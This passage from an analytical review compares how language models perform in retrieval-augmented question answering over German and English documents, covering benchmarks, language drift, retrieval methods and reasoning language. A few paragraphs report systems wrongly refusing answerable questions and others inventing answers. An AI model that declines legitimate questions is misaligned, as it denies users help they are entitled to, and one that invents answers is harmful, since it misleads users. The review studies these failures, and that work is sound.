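| Command R+ | 1.0 | 5.9 | 0.4 | 5.5 |

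Mistral Large and Command R+ have similar gaps, but apparently for different reasons. Command R+ almost always answered in German but was wrong more often than on English questions. Mistral Large was right almost as often as on English questions, but it frequently answered in English. A firm using Mistral Large could recover most of the loss by getting it to answer in German, but this would hardly help with Command R+.

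These estimates are rough. Models may answer in English more often on difficult questions, in which case fewer of the English answers would have been right. If all of them had the right content, Claude and Mistral Large would have no remaining gap. The estimates also depend on which bars in the chart are for German, and only the order of the legend indicates this. The other set, presumably for Chinese, has 0.3%, 5.1%, 5.9% and 4.3%. If the two sets were swapped, wrong-language answers would explain about 2 points each for Claude, Mistral Large and Command R+, and the contrast between the two open models would mostly disappear.

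The language detector could also make mistakes, for example when an answer is little more than names and numbers. But if it often misclassified short German answers as English, Liu and colleagues would also have found many wrong-language answers when some of the articles were in German, and these were rare.

### When half the articles are in German

In a second setting, one of the two useful articles is in German and the other is in English, and there are three distracting articles in each language. For example, one question is whether Germany or the United States won its first gold medal of the 2024 Olympics earlier. A German article covers Lukas Märtens's win in the 400-metre freestyle, and an English one covers the American relay team's win later the same day. Liu and colleagues included this setting because real systems may search in both languages. Their preliminary check on user queries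 supported this design choice.

This part of XRAG has only 300 questions for German, and they are different from the 1,000 above. The English version uses the original English questions and Google Translate's English translations of the German articles. GPT-4o scored 61.67% on the German version and 63.33% on the English one. Nova Pro had the second-highest German score, 53.00%, and scored 56.33% in English.

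To find out what causes the loss, Liu and colleagues replaced the German parts one after another. For GPT-4o, accuracy went from 61.67% to 63.00% with an English question, then to 65.00% with a translation of the useful German article, and back to 63.33% with translations of the distracting ones. Converted into correct answers out of 300, the results for the four models in this experiment are:

| Model | German question, mixed articles | English question, mixed articles | Useful German article also translated | Everything in English |
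|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 185 | 189 | 195 | 190 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 137 | 147 | 140 | 153 |
| Mistral Large | 126 | 128 | 130 | 137 |
| Command R+ | 120 | 123 | 130 | 131 |

None of these differences clearly exceeds sampling error. With separate sets of 300 questions, two scores would have to differ by about 8 points, or 23 or 24 questions, to be significantly different. Claude has the largest difference between the German and the fully English version, at 16 questions. That could still be significant in a paired test if no more than 66 of the 300 questions had different outcomes in the two versions. GPT-4o's difference of five questions would not be significant in a paired test, however many outcomes changed. All five models did better in English, which suggests a small real gap, but they answered the same questions, so their results are not independent.

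Liu and colleagues conclude from all four languages that the main difficulty is combining information across languages, not writing in a language other than English, because accuracy rose most when they translated the useful article. Translating it added an average of 3.8 points across the four models in Spanish and 4.7 in both Chinese and Arabic. In German it added only 0.7, and Claude's score fell. The conclusion may hold for the other three languages, but the German results don't support it. They also don't show which step matters most for German, or whether any step matters much.

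### One passage in different languages

When a model wrongly answers a question that needs two articles, it is hard to tell whether it failed to read a passage or failed to combine the two. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza used a simpler set-up in *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They gave the model a single passage containing the answer and changed only whether the passage was in the language of the question.

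All four models tested are open and small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The models were explicitly instructed, in the language of the question, to answer in that language. An answer counted as correct only if it contained the reference answer word for word.

The following results come from Global-MMLU, a collection of exam questions translated into 41 languages by people and software. The team removed the multiple-choice options, so the models had to write out their answers.

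| Model | Question | No passage (%) | Passage in the same language (%) | Passage in another language (%) | Also right, but in the wrong language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | English | 47.9 | 70.4 | 32.7 | 30.8 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | German | 41.1 | 67.1 | 48.8 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | English | 48.5 | 65.7 | 38.8 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | German | 32.0 | 53.4 | 37.6 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | English | 54.4 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 2.6 |
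| Gemma 2 9B | German | 47.2 | 66.8 | 54.2 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | English | 56.1 | 73.2 | 63.4 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | German | 36.8 | 62.9 | 44.4 | 5.3 |

A passage in the user's own language narrowed the gap for every model. Aya's gap fell from 6.8 points without a passage to 3.3 with one, and Qwen's fell from 19.3 to 10.3. This helps organisations that have their documents in both languages, because German passages can partly make up for what a model did not learn about a subject in German.

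Passages in another language produced a strange result for Aya. It scored 16.1 points higher in German than in English, because it often answered English questions in the language of the passage. If answers in the wrong language count as correct, Aya reaches 63.5% in English and 54.3% in German, and the gap becomes 9.2 points in favour of English. The scoring rule alone reverses the result. (The passages could be in any of the other languages, so this row is not a test of German questions over English documents.)

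In the German row, Aya scores 48.8% with a foreign-language passage and 67.1% with a German one. Chance cannot explain an 18-point difference on this many questions, but two features of the test probably inflate it.

One is the word-for-word scoring. Qi and colleagues identified useful passages by searching for the reference answer in the text, so a useful German passage contains the exact words the model needs and can copy. With a foreign passage, the model has to translate, and any translation that differs from the reference counts as wrong. The team looked at 40 such errors on another dataset, XQuAD, half in Spanish and half in Chinese. In most cases, the model had understood the passage and given a good answer in slightly different words.

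German grammar makes this worse. If the reference answer is "deutsche Sprache" (German language) and the model writes "der deutschen Sprache", the answer is marked wrong because of one letter. On XQuAD, which gives the same passage in every language, the gap between English and German was 11 to 18 points for the four models when the passage was in the user's language. Word endings probably account for some of that gap.

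The questions also differ. The search found a German passage with the answer for 1,611 of the 4,136 questions, and a passage in another language for 4,111. The score with German passages can only cover those 1,611 questions, which may be about easier or better-documented subjects.

The team also asked the same exam questions with their multiple-choice options, so the models only had to choose a letter, not write German or match the wording of a reference answer. Aya scored 75.2% on German questions with German passages and 74.2% with foreign-language ones. The other three models' scores differed by less than 2 points between the two. So the models could evidently use foreign-language passages, and most of the 18-point difference must come from writing the answer or from the way the team scored it.

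The language gap was also smaller when the models chose a lettered answer instead of writing one. With passages in the user's language, it was 2.1 points for Aya (3.3 for written answers), 6.3 for Llama (12.3), 1.7 for Gemma (2.4) and 3.9 for Qwen (10.3). Guessing explains part of that difference, because a random guess picks the right letter a quarter of the time.

Qi and colleagues conclude that the models understand passages in other languages well and that the main obstacle is answering in the right language. This seems to contradict XRAG, but the tests make different demands. The small models in Qi and colleagues' test read one passage, so they have little to combine, but they often fail to word the answer correctly. XRAG's large models write better German but have to do more reasoning, because they must find two facts among eight articles.

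Both teams found that irrelevant passages make answers worse. On the German multiple-choice questions, three distracting passages lowered Aya's accuracy from 74.7% to 70.2% when they were in German and to 70.3% when they were in other languages, so the language of the passages made almost no difference.

### Why answers drift into another language

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary based on the prompt and what it has written so far, and the program picks one with a high score. A German question makes German words likely, but English words also become more likely when the prompt is full of English articles. Once the model has written a few English words, it is more likely to continue in English.

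Li, Xu and Xie (2025), in *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied this drift in two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They tested English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian, but not German. They kept the question, the instructions and four worked examples in the same language and changed only the language of the passages.

Models were most likely to answer in a language other than that of the question when the passages were in English. On questions in Chinese, Llama 3 answered in Chinese 92.0% of the time with Chinese passages, 68.4% with English ones, and close to 80% with Arabic or Russian ones. When the models answered in another language, it was usually English, even if the prompt contained no English. Li and colleagues attribute this to the large share of English in the training data, which makes English words likely from the start.

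In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, however, Aya and Llama 3.2 often answered English questions in the language of the passage. Their training data may have included many English instructions followed by text and answers in other languages, which would make an English question a weaker cue for the answer's language than a German one. Neither team tested this explanation.

Li and colleagues argue that the models understand the passages and slip into the wrong language only while writing. In their written reasoning, the models often began in the right language and switched partway through. For Chinese questions with English passages, GPT-4o judged the content of the answers, regardless of language, to be right in 54.7% of cases for Llama 3 and 62.7% for Qwen. Many of the answers were therefore sound, but this is weak evidence that the models understood the passages, since nearly half of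 Llama 3's answers were wrong.

The problem is probably milder in German than in the languages of this study. In a sample of the drifted answers, the most common fault, at roughly 55% to 74% of cases, was a name in a different spelling or script. German uses the same alphabet as English and mostly keeps English names, so "Walmart" is correct in both. In XRAG, 1% to 12% of answers were in English, which is also well below the 32% of answers that Llama 3 gave in languages other than Chinese, although XRAG used much larger models.

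Even strong closed models can answer in the wrong language. *CURE-Med* (2026), a study of medical questions, found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept to the language of the question in only 1.9% of cases in Amharic and 2.2% in Yoruba. Models have far less training text in those languages than in German, so these figures don't indicate how often Gemini would answer a German question in another language.

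### Keeping the answer in German

The simplest remedy is to tell the model which language to use. *Retrieval-augmented generation in multilingual settings* (2024) reports that Command R, a smaller relative of Command R+, answered about half of non-English questions in English when the passages were English and the prompt did not mention a language. Telling the model to reply in the user's language reduced this considerably but did not eliminate it. The XRAG prompt also told models, in English, to answer in the language of the question, but Mistral Large apparently still failed to do so one time in eight.

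Translating the passages first may help when they come in many languages. In *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task*, models answered in the user's language more often when all the passages were translated into one language than when they were left in a mixture. With only English and German, the results from XRAG suggest otherwise, because models rarely answered in the wrong language when some of the articles were in German. German passages probably make the model more likely to answer in German.

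Li and colleagues propose changing the scores of the tokens while the model writes, a method they call soft constrained decoding. It sorts the vocabulary into tokens of the desired language, tokens of other languages, and neutral ones such as digits and punctuation. After the first five tokens of an answer, it adjusts each score z as follows:

- desired language: 1.1 × z
- neutral: z
- other languages: 0.9 × z

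Suppose a model is answering the German employee's question about notice periods, and the next token could be "Two" with a score of 20 or "Zwei" with a score of 19. The odds between two tokens are e raised to the difference of their scores, so "Two" is ahead by about 2.7 to 1. The adjustment changes the scores to 18.0 and 20.9, and now "Zwei" is ahead by about 18 to 1. An English token with a much higher score can still win, which allows for names and technical terms. (The formula assumes positive scores. Multiplying a negative score by 1.1 would make the token less likely.)

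The method worked well in all three non-English languages. These are the results for Llama 3 with English passages on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several passages. ROUGE measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Question | Right language, instruction only (%) | Right language, soft constraint (%) | ROUGE, instruction only | ROUGE, soft constraint |
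|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 68.4 | 90.6 | 0.182 | 0.306 |
| Arabic | 85.4 | 96.4 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 95.4 | 0.333 | 0.422 |

Some of the improvement in ROUGE comes merely from answering in the right language, since an English answer shares few words with a Chinese reference. Li and colleagues therefore also translated the drifted answers back into the language of the question and scored them again. For Chinese, the score was then 0.263, still below the 0.306 with the soft constraint, so keeping to one language seems to have improved the content as well.

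Forbidding all tokens of other languages worked less well. For Chinese questions, ROUGE fell to 0.155, below the score with an instruction alone, and the written reasoning shrank from an average of 104 tokens to 39. The models apparently needed to use some English to answer well.

This method would be harder to apply to German. A program can recognise Chinese, Arabic and Russian tokens by their script, but German and English share an alphabet. Tokens such as "in", "war" and "Hand" are words in both languages, and many shorter fragments occur in both. An operator would have to decide how to handle thousands of ambiguous tokens. Li and colleagues mention sorting tokens by other tokenizer-dependent rules, but did not test any on two languages with the same script.

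The method also requires access to the score of every token at every step. Anyone who runs an open model has this access, but the owners of closed models usually offer much less control. This is one of the few points in these experiments where openness makes a practical difference, because a firm can correct an open model's drift itself but has to rely largely on the prompt and the model's owner when the model is closed.

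Developers can also train a model to stay in the user's language. *CURE-Med* rewards the model during training for answering in the right language, and *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) proposes a training method for answering non-English questions from English passages. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) measures the language of the reasoning and that of the final answer separately, because a model may reason in one language and answer in another. If a German user sees only the final answer and it is in German, English reasoning would not count as a wrong-language answer.

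## A German machine manual, and questions it cannot answer

Machine manuals suit RAG well because they are long, each answer is usually in one place, and European manufacturers have to publish them in several languages. *Agri-Query* (Gun and Oksanen, 2025) tested nine language models on the English, French and German versions of one manual. With the best search method, the models were on average only 4 points less accurate in German than in English.

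That small gap is the net result of two larger, opposing effects, which the test weights equally. The models answered far fewer questions correctly from the German manual, but they more often declined to answer when the manual did not contain the answer.

All the questions were in English and the manual was in German, so the experiment measures how well the system answers across languages, in the opposite direction to most of XRAG. It does not measure how well the system answers questions asked in German.

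### The manual and the questions

The manual is for a fertiliser spreader, the Kverneland Exacta-TLX Geospread GS3. Each version has 165 pages and the same layout. Gun and Oksanen, who work on agricultural machinery at the Technical University of Munich, chose this machine because they knew it well enough to write the questions themselves.

The manual contains the answers to 54 of their 108 questions, such as what torque to apply to the vane lock nuts (50 Nm). The other 54, such as what the minimum baud rate of the RS 232 connection is, sound just as reasonable but have no answer there.

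The system cut the manual into passages of 200 tokens, each overlapping the next by 100, and gave the model the best three. The prompt told the model to answer in English and to respond "Unknown" or "Not found in context" if unsure. Eight of the nine models are open and small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the other is Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, judged whether each response matched the reference answer.

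These results are for hybrid retrieval, with the published shares converted back into numbers of questions. The last two columns correspond to what Gun and Oksanen call specificity, the share of unanswerable questions that the system declines.

| Model | Accuracy, English manual (%) | Accuracy, German manual (%) | Right answers of 54, English | Right answers of 54, German | Declined of 54, English | Declined of 54, German |
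|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.0 | 87.0 | 52 | 45 | 43 | 49 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.1 | 79.6 | 49 | 39 | 44 | 47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85.2 | 75.9 | 48 | 38 | 44 | 44 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.5 | 82.4 | 46 | 43 | 42 | 46 |
| Phi-3 14B | 79.6 | 76.9 | 47 | 40 | 39 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6 | 76.9 | 49 | 41 | 37 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 75.9 | 70.4 | 49 | 40 | 33 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 63.0 | 57.4 | 42 | 34 | 26 | 28 |
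| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.0 | 46.3 | 43 | 34 | 11 | 16 |

Llama 3.2 1B scored 50.0% in English, the same as a program that declined every question would. But the model attempted nearly every question and invented answers to 43 of the 54 unanswerable ones.

The accuracy gap is one question for Gemini, the closed model, and averages 4.4 points for the open models. Gemini still lost almost as many right answers on the German manual as the open models did, 7 compared with an average of 8. Its accuracy barely changed because it also correctly declined 6 more of the unanswerable questions.

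How much this matters depends on what users ask. If s is the share of questions that the documents can answer, then

accuracy = s × (share answered correctly) + (1 − s) × (share declined correctly)

In the test, s is 0.5. If 90% of real questions had an answer in the manual, Gemini's accuracy would be 94.6% on the English manual and 84.1% on the German one, and the gap would grow from 1 point to more than 10. An operator should therefore estimate s from real questions before drawing conclusions from a small gap on a balanced test.

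### Why keyword search fails across languages

Hybrid retrieval did best in both languages, but the two searches behind it behaved very differently. These are averages over the nine models:

| Retrieval | Answerable questions right, English manual (%) | Answerable questions right, German manual (%) | Unanswerable questions declined, English manual (%) | Unanswerable questions declined, German manual (%) |
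|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 76.7 | 9.7 | 71.8 | 86.6 |
| Semantic | 79.6 | 66.3 | 63.2 | 65.4 |
| Hybrid | 87.4 | 72.8 | 65.6 | 72.2 |

The answer to "What torque (in Nm) should be applied to the vane lock nuts?" might appear in a German manual as "Die Kontermuttern der Wurfschaufeln mit 50 Nm anziehen". The two sentences share only the term "Nm", which BM25 can use to find passages about torque, but not to identify which nuts they concern. The question also contains "in", but this is also a German word and is too common in a German manual to help.

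An embedding model trained on many languages can place "vane lock nuts" close to "Kontermuttern der Wurfschaufeln" even though the phrases share no words. Gun and Oksanen used gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, which they chose for its results on a multilingual benchmark. With this model, Gemini answered 44 of the 54 questions from the German manual, compared with 6 using only keyword search.

Keyword search can still work across languages when a question contains a name or code, such as "RS 232", that stays the same in German. A model can also answer a few questions correctly without any search, for example by guessing "yes" when asked whether to engage the tractor's parking brake before connecting the machine. Guessing would explain why Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, had the most right answers (8) with keyword search on the German manual.

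These keyword scores come from matching English questions against a German manual, so they don't show how well keyword search works when the questions are also in German. A German farm worker would ask about "Kontermuttern", a word the manual also uses. Stemming and compound splitting can do little for an English question. Translating the question into German first would probably recover much of the loss, but Gun and Oksanen did not try this.

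Hybrid retrieval beat semantic retrieval on the German manual, which is odd because keyword search, half of the hybrid method, was nearly useless there. The system merges the two ranked lists by adding up the inverse of each passage's rank in each list. The top passage of either list scores at least 1, so a useless keyword result will often take one of the three places. Keyword search may have made up for some of this by matching names and codes. But Gemini gained only one right answer from the merged search, while DeepSeek-R1 1.5B gained nine. If the merged search had found many more of the right passages, Gemini should have gained more. Perhaps the smaller models also benefited from receiving fewer passages that were related but wrong.

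### Search or reading?

Gun and Oksanen also ran the models without any search, giving them the entire manual of about 59,000 tokens. Gemini answered 48 of the 54 answerable questions correctly in each language, so it could evidently read the German text no worse than the English. With hybrid retrieval, it answered 52 correctly from the English manual and 45 from the German one, so most of its loss on the German manual probably comes from the search.

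This comparison isn't possible for the small models, because most of them failed when given the full manual. Llama 3.2 3B answered none of the 108 questions correctly in English. Supplying the full manual is also not a good way to avoid the search problem. With the full manual, Gemini declined only 27 of the 54 unanswerable questions in English and 26 in German, and invented answers to the rest.

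The 200-token passage length may have added to the loss, since 200 tokens usually hold less content in German than in English. But Gun and Oksanen report about 59,000 tokens for each of the manual's three versions, which suggests that the difference was smaller here or that they used one figure for all three.

### Why the models declined more often in German

Eight of the nine models declined more unanswerable questions with the German manual than with the English one, and the ninth declined the same number. A poor search makes declining easier, so these results don't show that the models are more careful with German text.

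When a user asks about the baud rate of the RS 232 connection, a good search finds the passage that describes the connector, and the model may then supply a baud rate from its training data. A poor search returns something about grease or tyres, which the model can easily identify as irrelevant. The averages fit this explanation. On the German manual, the models declined 86.6% of the unanswerable questions with keyword search, which found almost nothing useful, and 65.4% with semantic search. The two smallest models invented many answers even with unrelated passages. DeepSeek-R1 1.5B declined only 29 of the 54 questions.

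Specificity also doesn't measure how often a system wrongly declines answerable questions. Gun and Oksanen count these refusals together with wrong answers, so Gemini's 9 failures on the German manual could all be statements that the passages lack the answer, or they could all be wrong torque values. The difference matters considerably to someone working on the machine.

In *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, one system declined all ten unanswerable questions, but in each run it also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones. In about half of those wrong refusals, the search had found supporting evidence, and the study attributes these to a strict instruction in the prompt. Another system never gave a clean refusal and mostly hedged, admitting that the information was missing and then adding related facts. When deciding whether a response was a refusal,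 the LLM judge matched human judgments in only 45 of 80 cases, while simple rules matched them in 67. Gemma 3 must have graded similar responses in Agri-Query, but nobody checked how it graded them.

False refusals can differ by language even where correct ones don't. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested this with unsolvable maths problems in English, French and Greek. When prompted to watch for these, the natively multilingual models flagged them at about the same rate in all three languages, but they rejected more solvable problems in French and Greek. A model adapted to French abstained most in French, both rightly and wrongly. The paper didn't test German or retrieved documents, but if a RAG system showed the same pattern, German users would get more needless refusals even though the specificity scores looked equal.

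### How far the manual test reaches

Gun and Oksanen list most of the limits. They tested one manual, ran each experiment once, did no significance tests and never compared their judge with human graders. They also used Gemma 2 to judge answers from the full manual and Gemma 3 to judge answers from the searches. This makes it risky to compare Gemini's 48 right answers with its 52, but the comparison between languages holds because each judge graded answers in both languages.

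Because the answers were in English, the judge never had to grade German. Unequal strictness between the languages is therefore a much smaller concern here than in the Munich advice system, where it could have distorted the grades.

The German manual is dated June 2024, and the English and French ones June 2021. If Kverneland changed a setting in between, a model that correctly read the German manual could lose a point. The manuals have the same layout, which suggests there were few such changes.

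All nine models answered fewer questions correctly on the German manual, with drops of 3 to 10 questions. Such a consistent drop is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the models shared the same questions and search results. The differences in declined questions are smaller, at most 6, and could easily be due to chance for any single model.

### Native questions without an answer

An older test has German questions written by German speakers. For *NoMIRACL*, Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023) hired 31 native speakers to write questions in 18 languages. Each writer saw the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article and asked something the text did not answer. A hybrid search then fetched up to ten passages from the Wikipedia in that language, and an annotator marked each as relevant or not. Questions with no relevant passage became the unanswerable half of the test. One of these questions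 is what the AC button on a calculator stands for. The search found the article on calculators, which doesn't explain the button.

The models only had to respond "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know", following instructions in English. Thakur and colleagues report two failure rates. The hallucination rate is the share of unanswerable questions for which the model responds that the answer is present, and the error rate is the share of answerable questions for which it responds "I don't know".

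A model needs to do well on both answerable and unanswerable questions. Llama 2 70B treated every answerable English question as answerable, but it did the same with 97.6% of the unanswerable ones.

The published German figures cover two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Newer models have long replaced both, so the scores are only of historical interest, but they show how unstable the difference between a model's abstention rates in English and German can be. The team also tried three changes to the prompt for Mistral 7B.

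| Model and prompt | Hallucination rate, English (%) | Hallucination rate, German (%) | Error rate, English (%) | Error rate, German (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 19.2 | 29.5 | 41.6 | 36.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.8 | 38.2 | 8.0 | 21.6 |
| Mistral 7B, with the role of an evaluator | 62.4 | 53.5 | 3.2 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B, with the instructions repeated | 50.8 | 56.7 | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Mistral 7B, with an explanation first | 34.8 | 30.4 | 16.8 | 26.0 |

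With the standard prompt, Llama 3 hallucinated more in German and Mistral slightly more in English. When the instructions were repeated, Mistral hallucinated more in German. The test has at most 250 questions of each kind per language, so a difference of less than about 9 points between two hallucination rates near 50% may be due to chance. Llama 3's 10-point difference is probably real, because its rates are lower and so vary less by chance. Mistral's differences could all be due to chance.

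Mistral 7B overlooked answers more often in German than in English with all four prompts, and its error rate with the standard prompt was 13.6 points higher in German. The German questions in this native test may be harder than the English ones, but that explanation is less likely because Llama 3 overlooked slightly fewer answers in German. Mistral 7B apparently had trouble recognising German answers, whereas Llama 3 too often treated German passages without an answer as if they had one.

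Training can also shift the balance between hallucinated and missed answers. Thakur and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on other NoMIRACL questions in all 18 languages. Its English hallucination rate rose from 42.8% to 73.6%, while its German rate fell slightly, to 34.1%. The fine-tuned model missed 46.0% of the German answers but only 12.4% of the English ones. An operator who fine-tunes a model to abstain should therefore test it separately in each language.

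GPT-4 hallucinated on about a third of the unanswerable questions across all languages. The rate was lowest in Swahili, at 8.8%, and high in English and French. Thakur and colleagues suspect that a large Wikipedia makes the task harder because it usually contains a passage that comes close to answering the question. GPT-4's hallucination rate correlated moderately (0.39) with the size of the Wikipedia. The German manual seems to show the same effect, where a better search brings up more passages that almost answer the question. A firm with a large English document collection and a small German one might see more invented answers in English than in German.

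A newer study suggests the opposite for small languages. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) trained classifiers to mark the invented parts of answers and applied them to five open models in English, German, Danish and Icelandic. The models invented more in languages with less training text, above all in Icelandic. Up to 60% of the answers from the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, contained something invented, while the larger models generally did better. Because the models write their own answers in this test, it can reveal errors from weak command of a language that would not show up in a choice between two fixed responses.

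### German questions about German pages

Neither test compares the two kinds of search on German questions. *VisR-Bench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) does, using PDF documents from the web in 16 languages, about 18 pages long on average. GPT-4o wrote questions about individual pages in the language of the document, and the retriever had to find the right page in that document. The hit rates below are the share of questions for which that page was among the first five results. The English column covers only questions about running text and excludes the benchmark's separate English sets on figures and tables, because those are much harder for a text search.

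| Retriever | Kind | English text questions (%) | German questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | keyword | 89.1 | 86.9 |
| BGE-M3 | semantic, multilingual | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | semantic | 87.5 | 80.3 |
| BGE-large | semantic | 82.7 | 66.8 |
| SBERT | semantic | 77.0 | 48.5 |
| ColQwen2 | page images | 97.6 | 95.8 |

With German questions, keyword search was almost as good as the best semantic search on text. It collapsed in Agri-Query because the questions were in English.

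The two columns cover different documents, and some of the German questions concern tables or figures, so the difference between the columns does not measure the effect of language alone. BM25 is not trained on either language, so its scores show roughly how hard each set is. SBERT trailed it by 12 points in English and by 38 in German, and BGE-large by 6 and 20. BGE-M3 was slightly ahead in both. A poor choice of embedding model can thus lower scores far more in German than in English, and a test in English would hardly reveal the problem. The small English embedding model in the Munich advice system may have hurt its results in a similar way.

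These hit rates are probably higher than a firm would see. GPT-4o wrote each question from the page itself and probably reused the page's words, which helps BM25 in particular. Finding one page among 18 is also much easier than searching thousands of documents, since five pages picked at random would include the right one more than a quarter of the time.

Adding multilingual training questions barely changed the results in German. The team trained one version of ColQwen2 on the original, mostly English data and another on the same data plus the multilingual questions. The German hit rate for the first result rose from 72.0% to 72.7%, while the rate for the first five results fell from 93.2% to 93.0%. In Croatian, both rates rose by about 6 percentage points.

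A GPT model also graded the answers in the benchmark. With the retrieved pages, GPT-4o answered 84% of the English text questions and 80% of the German ones correctly. The small open models dropped much more in German, InternVL2-4B from 66% to 41% and Phi-4-multimodal from 51% to 38%. The Munich test showed the same pattern, but in both tests the effect of size can't be separated from that of openness. GPT-4o's perfect scores in some other languages suggest that the samples were small, so these figures deserve less trust than the hit rates.

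### Text extraction and preparation

Before a system can index a PDF, a program has to extract its text. *Retrieval or Representation?* (Asenov, Goldwater and colleagues, 2026) examines whether differences in retrieval between languages and methods come from the retriever or from this earlier step. The researchers kept BM25 and the VisR-Bench questions and changed only the extraction tool and how the words were processed.

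Averaged over the 15 languages other than English, the best combination for each raised the hit rate for the first five pages from 73.9% to 82.8%. Most of the large gains were in languages where the default processing had failed badly. Japanese went from 39.4% to 85.5%, mainly because Japanese is written without spaces and the default settings did not divide the text into words properly. In German there was much less to gain:

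| Extraction tool | German hit rate, words unchanged (%) | German hit rate, with stemming (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe (default) | 86.9 | 87.8 |
| EasyOCR | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| Ministral 3B | 88.1 | 89.4 |
| Mistral OCR 3 | 85.9 | 87.3 |

The best German result is 2.5 points above the default and about equal to BGE-M3's on the default text. Better extraction also raised the hit rate on English text questions, from 89.1% to as much as 91.4%. Text preparation therefore explains much of the difference between Japanese and English but very little of the difference between German and English, which was already small. Image search still found 6 points more of the German pages than BM25 did with the best-prepared text.

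Stemming added only 1 to 3 points here, whereas Braschler and Ripplinger saw much larger gains. The two studies used different measures, and searching one short document leaves less room for improvement. Asenov and colleagues did not try compound splitting, which brought the largest gains in the older study. Their German figures may understate how much good text preparation can help, especially for short questions over a large collection.

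Document preparation matters most when the answer is in a chart. On English questions about figures, BM25's hit rate rose from 46.1% to 77.2% when Ministral 3B, a small model that can read images, transcribed the pages. In one example, Adobe's tool left only a placeholder for a pie chart, while the others extracted the product names and percentages. German manuals and reports also contain such charts, but the team did not publish separate results for them.

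A model that describes charts can also put errors into the index. For one chart of tax revenue, Mistral OCR 3 gave a growth rate of about 6.0% for November 2013, and Ministral 3B gave about 7.5%. At least one of these figures is wrong, and a system that retrieved a wrong figure could answer faithfully from the passage and still be incorrect.

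## Models that reason in English about German documents

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace is usually in English, even when the question, the passages and the answer are all in German, so the model has to translate German evidence into English and its conclusion back into German. Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested whether a RAG system answers better if it reasons in German instead.

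With well-prepared passages, reasoning in German was about as good as in English and better than in French. On simple questions, however, the system got its best ratings without reasoning.

### Why the reasoning is in English

Developers teach models to reason partly by training them on worked examples. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most public collections of such examples are entirely in English. The developers of many large open models do not disclose which languages their examples were in.

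Reasoning in English usually gives better results, but *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) traces a substantial share of the wrong answers from English reasoning to mistakes in translating the question.

Models do not always reason in German when asked to. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) added the sentence "Bitte denken Sie immer auf Deutsch" (please always think in German) to German questions. Two models from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family wrote only about 1% of their reasoning in German.

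A stronger method is to write the first sentence of the trace in the desired language and let the model continue. With a German opening, the German share rose to 89% for one of the Qwen3 models and 59% for the other. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, but users of a closed model generally can't because its owner controls the trace.

### A German game world

Hauck and colleagues needed German documents whose contents a model could not have learned in training. They chose three sourcebooks for The Dark Eye (Das Schwarze Auge), a German tabletop role-playing game from 1984. The books describe regions of a fictional world in detail and total 1.13 million tokens.

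Without any search, the model's answers averaged 1.34 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a much larger model from the same family averaged 1.32. The few right answers were mostly about facts that also hold in the real world, such as how mangroves take root.

There are two sets of German questions:

- The single-passage set has 585 questions, each answerable from one section of a book. A language model drafted them, a second model criticised the drafts, and a person accepted, edited or rejected the results.
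- The multi-hop set has 30 harder questions that require information from several sections. The team wrote these by hand.

The team also cut the books into passages in two ways. One version uses fixed-length passages of about 500 tokens. In the other, each passage is one section of the book with the headings above it. For example, a paragraph about market stalls and taxes does not name its city, but the headings place it in Al'Anfa. The average passage length is the same in both versions.

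The generator is Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics card. It writes a search query, receives the three best passages, and then either searches again or answers. Hauck and colleagues forced it to reason in German, English or French by giving it an instruction and an opening sentence. They also tested it without a set reasoning language, in which case it reasoned in English, and with reasoning switched off. The answer always had to be in German.

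The questions and documents are all in German, so the experiment has no English score with which to measure the gap between English and German. It can only help explain such a gap, by showing whether reasoning in English contributes to weak German answers.

### The ratings

A larger Qwen3 model rated the answers to the single-passage questions. Three people who know the game well rated the multi-hop answers without knowing which setting had produced them. These are the results with section-based passages:

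| Reasoning | Single-passage, mean rating | Share rated 5 (%) | Share rated 1 (%) | Multi-hop, mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 3.491 | 40.0 | 18.8 | 2.778 |
| English | 3.670 | 42.4 | 15.6 | 3.000 |
| German | 3.701 | 45.0 | 15.9 | 2.889 |
| Unconstrained (English) | 3.718 | 45.5 | 15.7 | 3.011 |
| None | 3.903 | 55.2 | 13.7 | 2.778 |

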